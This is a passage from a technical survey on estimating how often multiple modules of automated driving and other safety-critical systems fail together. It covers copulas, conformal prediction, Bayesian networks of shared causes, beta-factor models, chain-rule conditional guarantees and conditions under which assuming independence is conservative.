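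A similar method works with a parametric copula. The copula sets the relative widths of the intervals, and held-out examples determine how far to scale them all up or down. A poor fit makes the regions larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

Recent methods do not use a copula. In *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025), Rousseau and Messoudi seek one interval per output, with joint coverage across all outputs. They divide each output's error by a typical error for that output and use the largest ratio as the score. They include the new example when calculating the typical errors, which preserves exchangeability without splitting the held-out data.

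The recommended method had the best average rank for region size among the seven methods tested on 29 data sets with 2 to 16 outputs, and it came first on 12 of them. The variant that corresponds to the copula method had no consistent advantage over the recommended method. Coverage was close to the 90% target on most data sets, but the recommended method reached only 87% on one set of solar-flare data.

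With $n$ held-out runs, conformal prediction cannot give a finite region for a failure probability below $1/(n+1)$, so a target of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 held-out runs with every module's error recorded. A fitted copula family can produce an estimate from far fewer runs, but that estimate depends on the family still being right for errors larger than any in the data.

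## Modelling shared causes with Bayesian networks

A copula fitted to test data records how strongly two modules' errors rise together, but not why. Supporters of Bayesian networks want the model to include the causes. Two modules can fail in the same run because of rain, low sun that dazzles the camera, an unusual scene, or a faulty component they both depend on. If a team lists these causes and measures how each module performs under them, it can calculate the dependence. It can also recalculate the dependence when conditions change, such as in a move from a dry city to a wet one, which a copula fitted in the dry city doesn't allow.

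The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any broken part and refers to their causes as triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curves. A slower car ahead on a curve is the triggering condition, and the radar detects it late. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which sets out the safety method for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, describes how rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery. Late detections therefore tend to coincide with long stopping distances.

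### How a network factorises a joint distribution

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark direct dependence. If an arrow runs from rain to camera failure, rain is a parent of camera failure. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the joint distribution is the product

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^n P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i).$$

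Any joint distribution equals a product of this kind if each factor conditions on all the earlier variables. A network leaves out every earlier variable that is not a parent, and each omission is a claim of conditional independence. Two failures $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given a cause $W$ if, for every value $w$ of the cause,

$$P(A\cap B\mid W=w)=P(A\mid W=w)\,P(B\mid W=w).$$

A camera failure then gives information about the radar only if the weather is unknown, in which case the failure makes rain more likely.

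Omitting arrows also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten modules that share one yes-or-no cause need 21 numbers: one for the cause and two for each module. An unrestricted joint distribution over the same eleven variables needs 2,047. Each probability table can also be estimated from its own data, so a team can take the frequency of rain from weather records and the camera's failure rate in rain from track tests.

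### A camera and a radar in the rain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains in 5% of runs. The camera fails with probability 0.02 in rain and 0.001 in dry weather, and the radar with probability 0.01 in rain and 0.001 in dry weather. The network has an arrow from rain to each sensor and none between the sensors. The marginal failure probabilities are

$$P(\text{camera})=0.05\times0.02+0.95\times0.001=0.00195,$$
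$$P(\text{radar})=0.05\times0.01+0.95\times0.001=0.00145.$$

Given the weather, the two failures are independent, so

$$P(\text{both})=0.05\times0.02\times0.01+0.95\times0.001\times0.001=0.00001095.$$

The product of the marginals is about 0.0000028, so the sensors fail together about 3.9 times as often as independence would predict. Both sensors fail in about 110 of every 10 million runs, and 100 of those runs are rainy. Observing a camera failure raises the probability of rain from 5% to 51%, which raises the probability of a radar failure from 0.00145 to 0.0056.

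Rain makes the failures dependent only because it affects both sensors. If the radar failed with probability 0.00145 in all weather, the joint probability would equal the product of the marginals exactly, however badly the camera coped with rain. (Rain is a simple case of a wider theory of joint failure, in which difficulty varies from one input to the next.)

If the vehicle moves to a place where it rains in 20% of runs, the team changes only the probability of rain, and the joint failure probability rises to about 0.000041. If the team has a guaranteed upper bound on each sensor's failure probability in each kind of weather, the same sum gives an upper bound on the joint failure probability, provided that the weather frequencies are right and the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather.

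That last condition is easy to violate. If the sensors fail mostly in heavy rain, they will fail together more often than calculated, because when the camera fails in a rainy run, the rain is probably heavy. Replacing the yes-or-no node with one that has several levels of rain fixes this, but it requires failure rates at each level.

### The beta factor

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* (Rausand and Lundteigen) traces nuclear engineers' first guideline on modelling shared causes to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The most common model, Fleming's beta factor, assumes that a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from events that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes it as still the default in functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508.

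This is the simplest network of its kind. It has one unnamed cause with an arrow to each channel, and when the cause occurs, every channel fails. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, the joint failure probability is approximately

$$\beta p+(1-\beta)^2p^2.$$

In the redundant example, $p$ is 0.0001. Lagos and Ávila put typical values of $\beta$ at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance.

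| Beta factor | Joint misses in 100 million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent channels) | 1 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 10% | 1,001 |
| 100% (always fail together) | 10,000 |

Almost all the joint misses come from the shared cause. With $\beta$ at 5%, a second detector reduces misses by a factor of about 20 instead of 10,000, and a third detector exposed to the same cause barely reduces them further.

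For rare failures, $\beta$ is nearly equal to the error correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between neural networks. Their results would correspond to a $\beta$ of roughly 60% to 70%. Those networks had high error rates, so the comparison is only approximate, but it is still a reason not to apply the usual 1% to 10% to learned modules without evidence.

The beta factor model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every channel in a group of three or more, although a cause may defeat only some of them. In the binomial failure rate model, a shared shock defeats each channel independently with some probability. Suppose that a shock accompanies one demand in 500 and makes each detector miss with probability 5%. Each detector then misses with probability 0.0001, and any two miss together as often as under a beta factor of 5%. However, the two models give different probabilities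 that three detectors all miss together.

| Event, in 100 million demands | Beta factor of 5% | Binomial shocks |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors miss | 500 | 25 |
| At least two of the three miss | 503 | 1,450 |

The beta factor model is therefore more cautious for a system that fails only if all three detectors miss, but less cautious for a system that needs two detections. Lagos and Ávila found similar differences between models in larger systems. They matched six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise beta factor of 20% and applied them to systems of 30 components. The average number of components lost in the first failure event ranged from 1.24 to 6.0, depending on the model.

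Joint failures are rare, so $\beta$ is hard to estimate from data and engineers often rely on judgement. For digital control systems in nuclear plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds up scores from a checklist and divides the total by 51,000, which allows values from about 0.001 to 0.3. The alpha-factor model uses more parameters, namely the shares of failure events that involve exactly one, two, three or more components. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers usually have a lot of data on a component's total failure rate and very little on these shares. It also notes that a statistical model of every individual cause could make the shares obsolete, if the information existed. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* (O'Connor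 and Mosleh) takes a step in that direction by adding causes to the model.

### Networks built for automated driving

Research on automated driving models the causes separately. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built a network for a lidar perception system with seven nodes: weather, road condition, illumination, reflection, occlusion (another object blocks the view), truncation (the object is only partly in view) and whether the system misses the object. Two lidar experts drew the arrows between the nodes. In their network, weather affects road condition and illumination, which affect reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation affect whether the system misses the object.

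Adee and colleagues estimated the probabilities from about 20,000 labelled examples, recorded mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. They divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and estimated a separate set of tables for each, which let them map the probability of a miss around the car, both overall and under given conditions. Misses were more common far from the car and when other objects largely hid the target. Given the value of one condition at a time, the network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72% to 76%, which is much too coarse to support claims about failures that occur once in 10,000 demands. The network also covers only one type of sensor, so it cannot give a joint failure probability. Adee and colleagues leave the search for triggering conditions common to several kinds of sensor to future work.

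*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) models two sensors and the software that fuses their outputs. The network's other four nodes are object size, object distance, traffic density and occlusion. Size and occlusion affect the first sensor, while density and distance affect the second. Dense traffic also causes occlusion, so it affects both sensors.

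Gansch and colleagues invented plausible probabilities and used them to compare the network with a fault tree, the standard diagram for combining yes-or-no events assumed to be independent. They computed how much each condition contributes to the whole system's misses. Changing the traffic from light to dense multiplies the miss probability by 9.6, almost entirely through the second sensor. The effect through occlusion and the first sensor alone is a factor of 1.2.

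The tables also give a probability of about 0.000193 that both sensors miss the same object. This is only 6% above the product of the two marginal miss probabilities, because traffic density barely changes the first sensor's miss rate. Two sensors' misses can therefore share a cause and still be nearly independent. The tables are invented, so these figures are not evidence about real sensors.

The paper's main point is that arrows should run from cause to effect. Any Bayesian network that matches the data gives the correct joint failure probability, but only a causal one can be used to predict how a design change would affect it. In a smaller example, the camera misses 4.8% of objects in bright scenes and 5.5% overall, because bright scenes are usually sunny and sunshine makes detection easier. Forcing brightness to be high in all weather would raise misses to about 5.9%. An engineer who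 relied on the correlation would build a brightness adjustment that raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one who used the causal calculation would aim for medium brightness and lower it to 5.39%.

The BMW framework comes closest to a system-level figure. In its worked example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the car brakes if at least two of its radar, camera and lidar channels request it. The network's nodes include each channel's detection distance, the car's speed, the other vehicle's type, mass and position, the control error, the collision speed and the injury. The distributions of speed and position come from customer cars, the sensors' performance from 1,000 test-track runs, and the injury risk from published models. The framework still uses a copula, which it fits to the position and speed data.

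Simulating 100,000 encounters from this network gave a probability of $5.6\times10^{-5}$ per encounter of an injury at or above the second of three severity levels. At 0.02 encounters per hour, that is $1.1\times10^{-6}$ injuries per hour, about ten times the total allowed for all scenarios. High speed dominated the risk in the simulation, so the remedy was to limit the car's speed relative to the neighbouring lanes.

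The example still depends on an independence assumption. The three channels missed the obstacle completely in 0, 1 and 2 of the 1,000 runs. The framework's formula, $(\text{misses}+1)/(\text{runs}+2)$, gives failure probabilities of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. (The published figures are ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip.) If complete misses are independent, at least two channels fail in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Without that assumption, the same marginals allow up to 300. The framework's argument for independence is that the channels use different sensor types and separate training data, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that separate training data reduced error correlation only modestly.

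### Causes that nobody listed

Critics object that a network contains only the causes its builders thought of, and a missing shared cause usually makes joint failures look rarer than they are. The tables are also a weakness. Gansch and colleagues accept that experts' probability estimates are prone to bias, and recommend using experts to draw the arrows and data to fill in the tables. But data are scarce for rare conditions such as tunnel lighting, which Adee and colleagues say seldom appears in recordings, though it may matter for safety. Some cells of their map were zero while neighbouring cells had much higher values.

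Defenders reply that teams can search for missing causes systematically. The BMW framework does this with designed experiments. In its example, which uses simulated measurements with known causes, varying four factors one at a time over 100 runs missed the effect of the other vehicle's orientation. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 runs, found that effect and its interaction with speed. The framework also recommends keeping a weak factor in the network if it affects several redundant channels, because its effect on joint failures may be larger than its effect on any single channel.

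Data can also show that a finished network is incomplete. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested the lidar network as follows.

1. Learn the tables from 80% of the data and keep the rest for testing.
2. For each test example, look up the probability that the network gives to what actually happened, such as a miss under the recorded conditions.
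3. Find the share of training examples with a probability at least as low. If this share is below 5%, the example counts as surprising.
4. Flag a scene if more than 5% of its examples are surprising, and ask experts what the network has left out.

The test flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to inspect. The experts found a possible missing cause in 33 of 62 scenes flagged for unexpected misses, and most often named traffic density or vehicle dimensions. Repeating the test after adding a cause shows whether it helps.

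| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban setting affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |

The urban results were inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from towns. The test finds causes that make recorded scenes surprising, so it cannot find one that never occurred in the recordings. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a network may remain incomplete after many rounds, and that traffic density may stand in for a third, unidentified cause. They also examined one node at a time, but a missing cause matters most for joint failures when it affects two modules at once.

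The BMW framework describes a more direct check for that case. The team compares the residuals, the part of each module's error that the listed causes don't explain. If the residuals of two modules are correlated, the modules share something that the network lacks. The framework reports such a correlation between the camera's position and velocity errors, which arises because the camera computes velocity from successive positions. It recommends either adding the missing cause or fitting a copula to the residuals. The check uses the ordinary errors that occur in every run, so it doesn't need data on joint failures, but it can't detect a cause that matters only when a module fails outright.

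## Guarantees conditioned on upstream success

A Bayesian network can be badly wrong if its builders miss a shared cause. Conditional guarantees remove the need to search for such causes. The planning team bounds how often planning fails in the runs where perception succeeded, rather than over all runs. The probability that every module succeeds is exactly the product of each module's probability of success given that all earlier modules succeeded, however the failures depend on one another.

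### The chain rule

With perception, planning and control numbered 1, 2 and 3 as before, let $A_i^c$ be the event that module $i$ succeeds. The chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{all succeed})=P(A_1^c)\;P(A_2^c\mid A_1^c)\;P(A_3^c\mid A_1^c\cap A_2^c).$$

Each conditional probability is a ratio. The second factor, for example, is $P(A_1^c\cap A_2^c)/P(A_1^c)$, so its denominator cancels the first factor. After all the cancelling, only the probability that all three succeed remains, whether or not the failures are independent.

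In the series example, the terms come from counting runs in order.

| Module | Runs with no earlier failure | Failures among them | Conditional failure probability | Marginal failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Planning | 9,900 | 10 | 0.00101 | 0.004 |
| Control | 9,890 | 4 | 0.00040 | 0.001 |

The success probability is

$$\frac{9{,}900}{10{,}000}\times\frac{9{,}890}{9{,}900}\times\frac{9{,}886}{9{,}890}=0.9886,$$

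so at least one module fails with probability 0.0114, the true figure.

The rule also works with upper bounds. If module $k$ fails with probability at most $\epsilon_k$ given that all earlier modules succeeded, then all of them succeed with probability at least $(1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)\cdots(1-\epsilon_n)$. Li proves this for any chain of modules and calls the condition a "survival-conditional" guarantee.

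Almost all of the improvement over the plain sum of 0.015 comes from the smaller numbers in the fourth column, which already exclude the overlaps that Hunter's bound subtracts. Multiplying instead of adding contributes very little, as in the earlier comparisons between independence and the union bound.

### Multiplying marginal guarantees by mistake

The product formula is not valid for marginal guarantees. Suppose that ten modules each fail in 5% of runs and that no two ever fail in the same run. The true success probability is then 0.50, but multiplying ten success probabilities of 0.95 gives 0.60. The formula needs each module's failure rate among the runs in which all earlier modules succeeded. That rate is 5 in 95, or 5.3%, for the second module and 5 in 55, or 9.1%, for the tenth.

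A marginal guarantee does imply a weaker conditional one. If the first module fails with probability at most $\epsilon_1$ and the second with probability at most $\epsilon_2$, the second fails with probability at most $\epsilon_2/(1-\epsilon_1)$ given that the first succeeded. Putting this into the product gives

$$(1-\epsilon_1)\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon_2}{1-\epsilon_1}\Big)=1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2,$$

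which is the union bound again. The correction cancels exactly what multiplication had gained.

Conformal prediction guarantees are easy to multiply by mistake because they look like success probabilities. Ordinary split conformal prediction calibrates a stage on all the held-out runs, and its coverage is an average over all new runs, including those in which an earlier stage failed. If a stage's errors are concentrated in the runs that earlier stages passed, its coverage in those runs is below the stated level. Li points out that ordinary split conformal coverage does not automatically provide a guarantee conditional on upstream success, and leaves checking this in the two-stage security pipeline to future work.

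A team can get the conditional guarantee by calibrating each stage only on held-out runs that passed every earlier stage. Each stage needs a fresh batch of held-out runs, so that the earlier stages' limits are fixed before the team selects the surviving runs. Those runs are then exchangeable with a new surviving run, so the usual conformal argument applies.

### Testing on the inputs that arrive

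A conditional guarantee for planning requires tests on the inputs that planning receives when perception succeeds, which can still contain errors. If the perception specification allows a distance error of up to one metre, the planner has to handle errors just below a metre as often as the real perception module produces them. The scenes in which perception succeeds also differ from the full mix, because perception succeeds more often in easy scenes.

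Updating perception can change both the errors and the scenes that reach planning, so the old conditional failure probability for planning no longer applies. Suppose in the series example a new perception module correctly handles all 30 runs in which perception and planning used to fail together, but planning still fails in them because the scenes are hard. Perception now fails in 70 of 10,000 runs instead of 100. Planning fails in 40 of the 9,930 runs that perception passes, so its conditional failure probability rises from 0.00101 to 0.00403. The system still fails in 114 runs. A team that combined the new perception figure with the old planning and control figures would report a system failure probability of 0.0084 instead of 0.0114, an improvement that did not happen.

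A team that runs the whole pipeline can count its failed runs directly, without estimating the factors. The factors become useful when the team has different amounts of data for different stages, for instance when it can replay recorded perception outputs to a planner many times. A team that changes only the last module can also keep the earlier factors, as long as the change doesn't alter the earlier modules' inputs.

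In a moving vehicle, control usually feeds back into perception, so no module is upstream of the others for a whole run. Researchers in formal verification therefore apply the chain rule over time and condition on the state the vehicle has reached.

### Passing distributions from one stretch to the next

Watson and colleagues divide a journey into stretches, each with one environmental condition. They describe the vehicle by a finite list of states plus an error state that it cannot leave. For each stretch and starting state, they calculate the probability of reaching the error state and the probability of ending in each of the other states. Combining these with a distribution over starting states gives the stretch's failure probability. Removing the failed runs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives the surviving runs' distribution over starting states for the next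 stretch.

The composition rule needs only a set that contains the survivors' distribution, not the exact distribution. Suppose that for every starting distribution in some set, the first stretch fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and its survivors have a distribution in a second set. If the second stretch fails with probability at most $\epsilon'$ for every distribution in that second set, then by the chain rule the two together fail with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)(1-\epsilon')$. A team can replace the first stretch without retesting the second, provided the survivors' distribution is still in the second set.

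A small example from the paper has two ordinary states. In one stretch, a vehicle in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1, moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.7. If neither state has more than 70% of the probability at the start, the vehicle fails in that stretch with probability at most $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.1=0.17$. (The paper gives 0.15, which is too low when state 1 starts with 70%.) Among the survivors, state 1 has at most about 58% and state 2 at most about 63%. Both are below 70%, so the same bound applies to the next stretch. The probability of failure within two stretches is therefore at most $1-0.83^2=0.311$, and the exact worst case is 0.301.

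The larger case is the taxiway network that performs much worse in the dark. Each stretch lasts 20 time steps. The table gives the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline or turning too far from its direction. The stated starting condition holds with at least 90% probability.

| Two stretches | Start centred and straight | Start near the centre | Start far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
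| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |

The same bright stretch is far riskier for an aircraft that enters it off-centre. From the two more central starts, a dark stretch followed by a bright one is riskier than the reverse, probably because aircraft that survive the dark stretch enter the bright one in poor positions. A failure rate for bright stretches measured only from good starts would miss this effect. A single model built from pooled bright and dark images gives a failure probability of 0.307 from the centred start, which is about ten times too high for two bright stretches and little more than half the figure for two dark ones.

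Watson and colleagues also bound the failure probability of journeys whose order and length are unknown in advance. They search for a set of starting distributions that every possible stretch maps back into the same set, so that one bound applies to every stretch. With only bright stretches, the bound is 0.01 per stretch and grows to 0.096 over ten. If each stretch may be bright or dark, the bound is 0.306 per stretch and reaches 0.97 over ten, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

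The results for a simulated model race car are similar. Four right turns from a good start fail with probability 0.069, four left turns with probability 0.338, and straights never fail. For any track made of right turns and straights, the reusable bound is 0.13 per segment, or 0.43 for four segments. Allowing left turns raises the bound to 0.74 per segment. Watson and colleagues warn that the models are coarse and that readers should treat the absolute probabilities with caution.

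### A perception model for automatic braking

The taxiway model treats measured frequencies as the true probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues model a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, and they replace each measured frequency with an interval. They build the perception model in three steps.

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, compute a confidence interval for the probability that the detector reports the obstacle. The intervals share one allowance for error through the union bound.
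3. Widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. A logistic curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of how much.

They combine this with a model of the braking rule and the car's motion that includes every movement the real car could make. A model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping in time that are consistent with all the intervals.

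The test in CARLA, a driving simulator, used the object detector YOLO11 with a red car as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues built the perception model from 181,000 detection records collected at a constant 6 metres per second. Separately, they ran the full braking system 500 times from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so the crash probability is between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The range from their method contained the corresponding safety probabilities at every bin width they tried. Without the third step, it did so only for narrow bins. The range from an earlier method that uses the raw frequencies did not contain them at any width.

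The perception model conditions on distance and not on the whole run, so a model built from data recorded at one speed gave a valid range for a system that drove at another. Engineers could also change the braking rule and recalculate without new images. However, the ranges became very wide for large bins. The guarantee also assumes that the widening in the third step is large enough, which Cleaveland and colleagues found largely true in their experiments but have not proved in general.

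Both verification methods bring back a form of independence, because they draw the perception output afresh at each time step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and conditions. Real errors often persist. A detector that misses a car in one frame because of its colour or the lighting will probably miss it in the next, even at a slightly different distance. Redrawing the output at each step gives the modelled detector many separate chances to detect the car, which can make a long series of misses look far rarer than it is. Fixing this requires adding the missing cause to the state, so the engineer must again search for causes.

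### One score for the whole pipeline

If the same team controls every stage, it can calibrate them all at once without separating the failures. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes this for language-processing pipelines. Every stage gives each held-out example a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning a poorer fit. The method keeps the largest score for each of the $n$ examples and sets a single limit from these maxima, using the same conformal rule as before with a target of $1-\alpha$.

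All stages stay within the limit exactly when the largest score does, so the ordinary conformal argument guarantees that the whole pipeline is covered with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If no two maxima are equal, the coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, so the method is only slightly conservative. The maxima already reflect any dependence between the stages, so there is no need to model it. The repair to the time-series copula method uses the same idea.

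Kotte tested the method on a pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links each one to a knowledge base entry and assigns it a type. With 1,000 calibration sentences, 500 test sentences and a 90% target, the reported joint coverage was as follows.

| Calibration | Joint coverage |
|---|---|
| Each stage separately at 90% | 86.5% |
| Union bound | 93.4% |
| Single maximum score | 96.4% |

Kotte presents the highest coverage as the best, but the theorem predicts about 90%, and a method that removes waste should not cover more than the union bound does. At an 80% target, the single score covered only 76.6%. Kotte attributes this shortfall to the union bound being more flexible at loose targets, but that cannot explain it because the theorem holds at every target. A more likely reason is that the calibration and test sets were not exchangeable. For the first stage at a 95% target, coverage was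 90.6% on the original split but averaged 95.0% when Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random, a gap of more than three standard deviations.

A more serious problem is that Kotte's formulas use the probability the model gives to its predicted answer, whereas conformal prediction scores the correct answer. A sentence then counts as covered if the pipeline is confident about it, whether or not the output is right. When Kotte applied the calibrated limits to tweets and Wikipedia text, the single score covered 100% of the sentences, which is hard to read as evidence of accuracy. The theorem is sound, but these experiments provide little evidence of how often the whole pipeline is correct.

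Joint calibration also needs the raw scores of every stage on the same runs. Li recommends it whenever a team has those scores, and offers the tree bound for pipelines whose suppliers release only pass-or-fail records. Changing any stage requires calibrating the pipeline again.

### A second channel that may be perfect

For a redundant system, the chain rule gives the joint failure probability as

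$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A),$$

so the second factor is conditional on the first channel's failure. The difference can be large. Take two modules that each fail with probability 0.05, with Li's average error correlation of 0.298. The second fails in 3.5% of the runs in which the first succeeds and in 33% of those in which it fails. A team can measure the second figure only on demands that the first channel missed, and in the redundant example that is one demand in 10,000.

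In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way round this for a channel simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. Call a channel perfect if it never fails on any demand it could meet, and let $q$ be the probability that the second channel is not perfect. The second channel can fail only if it is imperfect, so

$$P(A\cap B)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and the second channel is imperfect})=P(A)\,q.$$

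The equality requires the first channel's failure on a random demand to be independent of the second channel's imperfection. This is much easier to defend than independence between two failures, which can coincide because some demands are hard for both channels. Perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. If an assessor already knows the first channel's failure probability, learning that the second contains a fault gives no reason to change that probability.

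In the redundant example, suppose that the second detector is imperfect with probability 0.01. Both detectors then miss with probability at most 0.000001 per demand, which is one hundredth of the Fréchet upper bound and 100 times the value under independence. This bound averages over the assessor's uncertainty about the second detector. If that detector is perfect, the two never miss together, but if it is imperfect, they could miss together as often as once in 10,000 demands.

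The argument requires $q$ to be the probability that the second channel is imperfect, not its failure rate, because a channel that fails once in a million demands is certainly imperfect. Testing alone cannot establish perfection, so the estimate of $q$ has to rest largely on proof, simplicity and the quality of the development process. Perfection must also cover everything the channel needs to do its job, because a flawless program that reads a faulty sensor or implements a wrong requirement can still miss an obstacle.

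Assessors seldom know the first channel's failure probability exactly either, and their doubts about the two channels may be linked, for example if both teams might have misread the same requirement. Suppose an assessor considers two cases equally likely. In one, the first channel fails with probability 0.00002 and $q$ is 0.002. In the other, the values are 0.00018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.0001 and 0.01, but the average of the product is 0.00000164, 64% more than the product of the averages.

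These conditions rule out a learned detector as the possibly perfect channel. Its probability of imperfection is practically 1, so the formula reduces to the first channel's failure probability, which the Fréchet bound already gives. The argument suits a learned detector paired with a much simpler check, such as a rule that triggers braking whenever a range sensor reports anything closer than a fixed distance.

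## When assuming independent failures is safe

Littlewood and Rushby's argument avoids assuming that two channels fail independently. Many safety calculations still assume independence, because multiplying marginal failure probabilities is easy and testing modules separately gives only those marginals. Learned modules almost never fail exactly independently, but for some systems the assumption is conservative. Whether it is depends on how the modules are arranged and whether they fail together more or less often than they would by chance.

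### One covariance with opposite effects

Let $X$ be 1 in runs where the first module fails and 0 in all other runs, and let $Y$ do the same for the second module. The averages of $X$ and $Y$ are the marginals $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $XY$ is 1 only when both modules fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which gives

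$$P(A\cap B)=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

This is the failure probability of a redundant pair. A series pair fails if either module does, and subtracting the overlap from the sum of the marginals gives

$$P(A\cup B)=p_1+p_2-p_1p_2-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Without the covariance, each formula is the answer under independence. The same covariance therefore raises one failure probability and lowers the other.

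| Arrangement | Positive covariance | Negative covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Independence overstates the failure probability (safe) | Independence understates it (unsafe) |
| Redundant | Independence understates it (unsafe) | Independence overstates it (safe) |

In the series example, perception and planning failures have a covariance of $0.003-0.00004=0.00296$. Assuming independence gives a probability of 0.01396 that at least one of them fails, while the true value is 0.011. If two redundant channels had the same marginals and overlap, they would fail together with probability 0.003, 75 times the independent figure.

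Negative dependence can arise by design. If a vehicle stops as soon as perception fails, planning cannot fail in that run. The if-then contracts of the braking example can have the same effect. The failures then never overlap, so the chain's failure probability is exactly the sum of the marginals. Assuming independence understates this probability, but only by the product of the two marginals, which for perception and planning is 0.00004 out of 0.014.

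### Association

With three or more modules, positive covariance between every pair does not guarantee that assuming independence is safe for a chain. In Li's cases A and B, every pair of stages has a slightly positive covariance. Yet the chain in case B fails more often than independence predicts. In case A, all three stages fail together with probability only 0.04, whereas independence gives 0.125. So even when every pair is positively correlated, assuming independence can underestimate the failure probability of a chain and overestimate that of a redundant system, the reverse of the rule for two modules.

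Bhardwaj and colleagues show that, for a chain of modules, the difference between the true success probability and the product of the separate ones is a weighted sum of covariances, each between one module's success and the joint success of all the modules after it. In case B, the first stage works in half of all runs but in only 15% of the runs where the other two work, so the covariance between its success and their joint success is strongly negative.

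James Esary, Frank Proschan and David Walkup published a condition in 1967 that rules out such cases for any number of modules. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Oslo, define it as follows. Let $T_i$ be 1 if module $i$ works and 0 if it fails. The variables $T_1,\dots,T_n$ are associated if

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Gamma(T),\Delta(T)\big)\ge0$$

for every pair of yes-or-no functions $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ that never switch from yes to no when a failed module starts working. "Module 1 works" is such a function, and so is "modules 2 and 3 both work". Association gives two product inequalities:

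$$P(\text{all succeed})\ge\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P(\text{all fail})\ge\prod_i p_i.$$

The first inequality follows from setting $\Gamma = T_1$ and $\Delta = T_2\cdots T_n$. Their covariance is not negative, so the probability that all modules succeed is at least $1-p_1$ times the probability that modules 2 to $n$ all succeed. Repeating this step for the remaining modules gives the lower bound $\prod_{i=1}^n (1-p_i)$. The second inequality follows in the same way, because the failure indicators $1-T_i$ are associated whenever the $T_i$ are. So for associated modules, assuming independence gives an upper bound on the failure probability of a series system and a lower bound on that of a redundant one.

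Engineers cannot check association by testing modules separately, but they can give reasons for it. Independent variables are associated, and so are nondecreasing functions of associated variables. If each module's success depends on visibility, road grip and random factors of its own, all independent of one another, and improving any factor never hurts a module, then the modules' successes are associated. The argument fails if a condition helps one module and harms another, as darkness might help a laser scanner and harm a camera.

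### Two sensors and one planner

Many vehicles combine both arrangements. Suppose a planner receives an obstacle report if either of two sensors detects the obstacle, so the system fails if the planner fails or both sensors miss. In this invented example, each sensor misses 100 obstacles per million demands, and the planner fails 100 times per million. If all failures were independent, both sensors would miss the same obstacle 0.01 times per million demands, and the system would fail 100.01 times.

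If the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, both sensors miss about 60 obstacles in a million. If the planner also fails on those 60, the system fails 100 times. If the planner fails only on other demands, the system fails 160 times. Dependence between the sensors therefore raises the system's failure rate, while overlap between the sensors' joint failures and the planner's lowers it. Huseby and Dahl conclude that, for an arbitrary structure, one cannot tell in advance whether wrongly assuming independence will overestimate or underestimate the probability of system failure.

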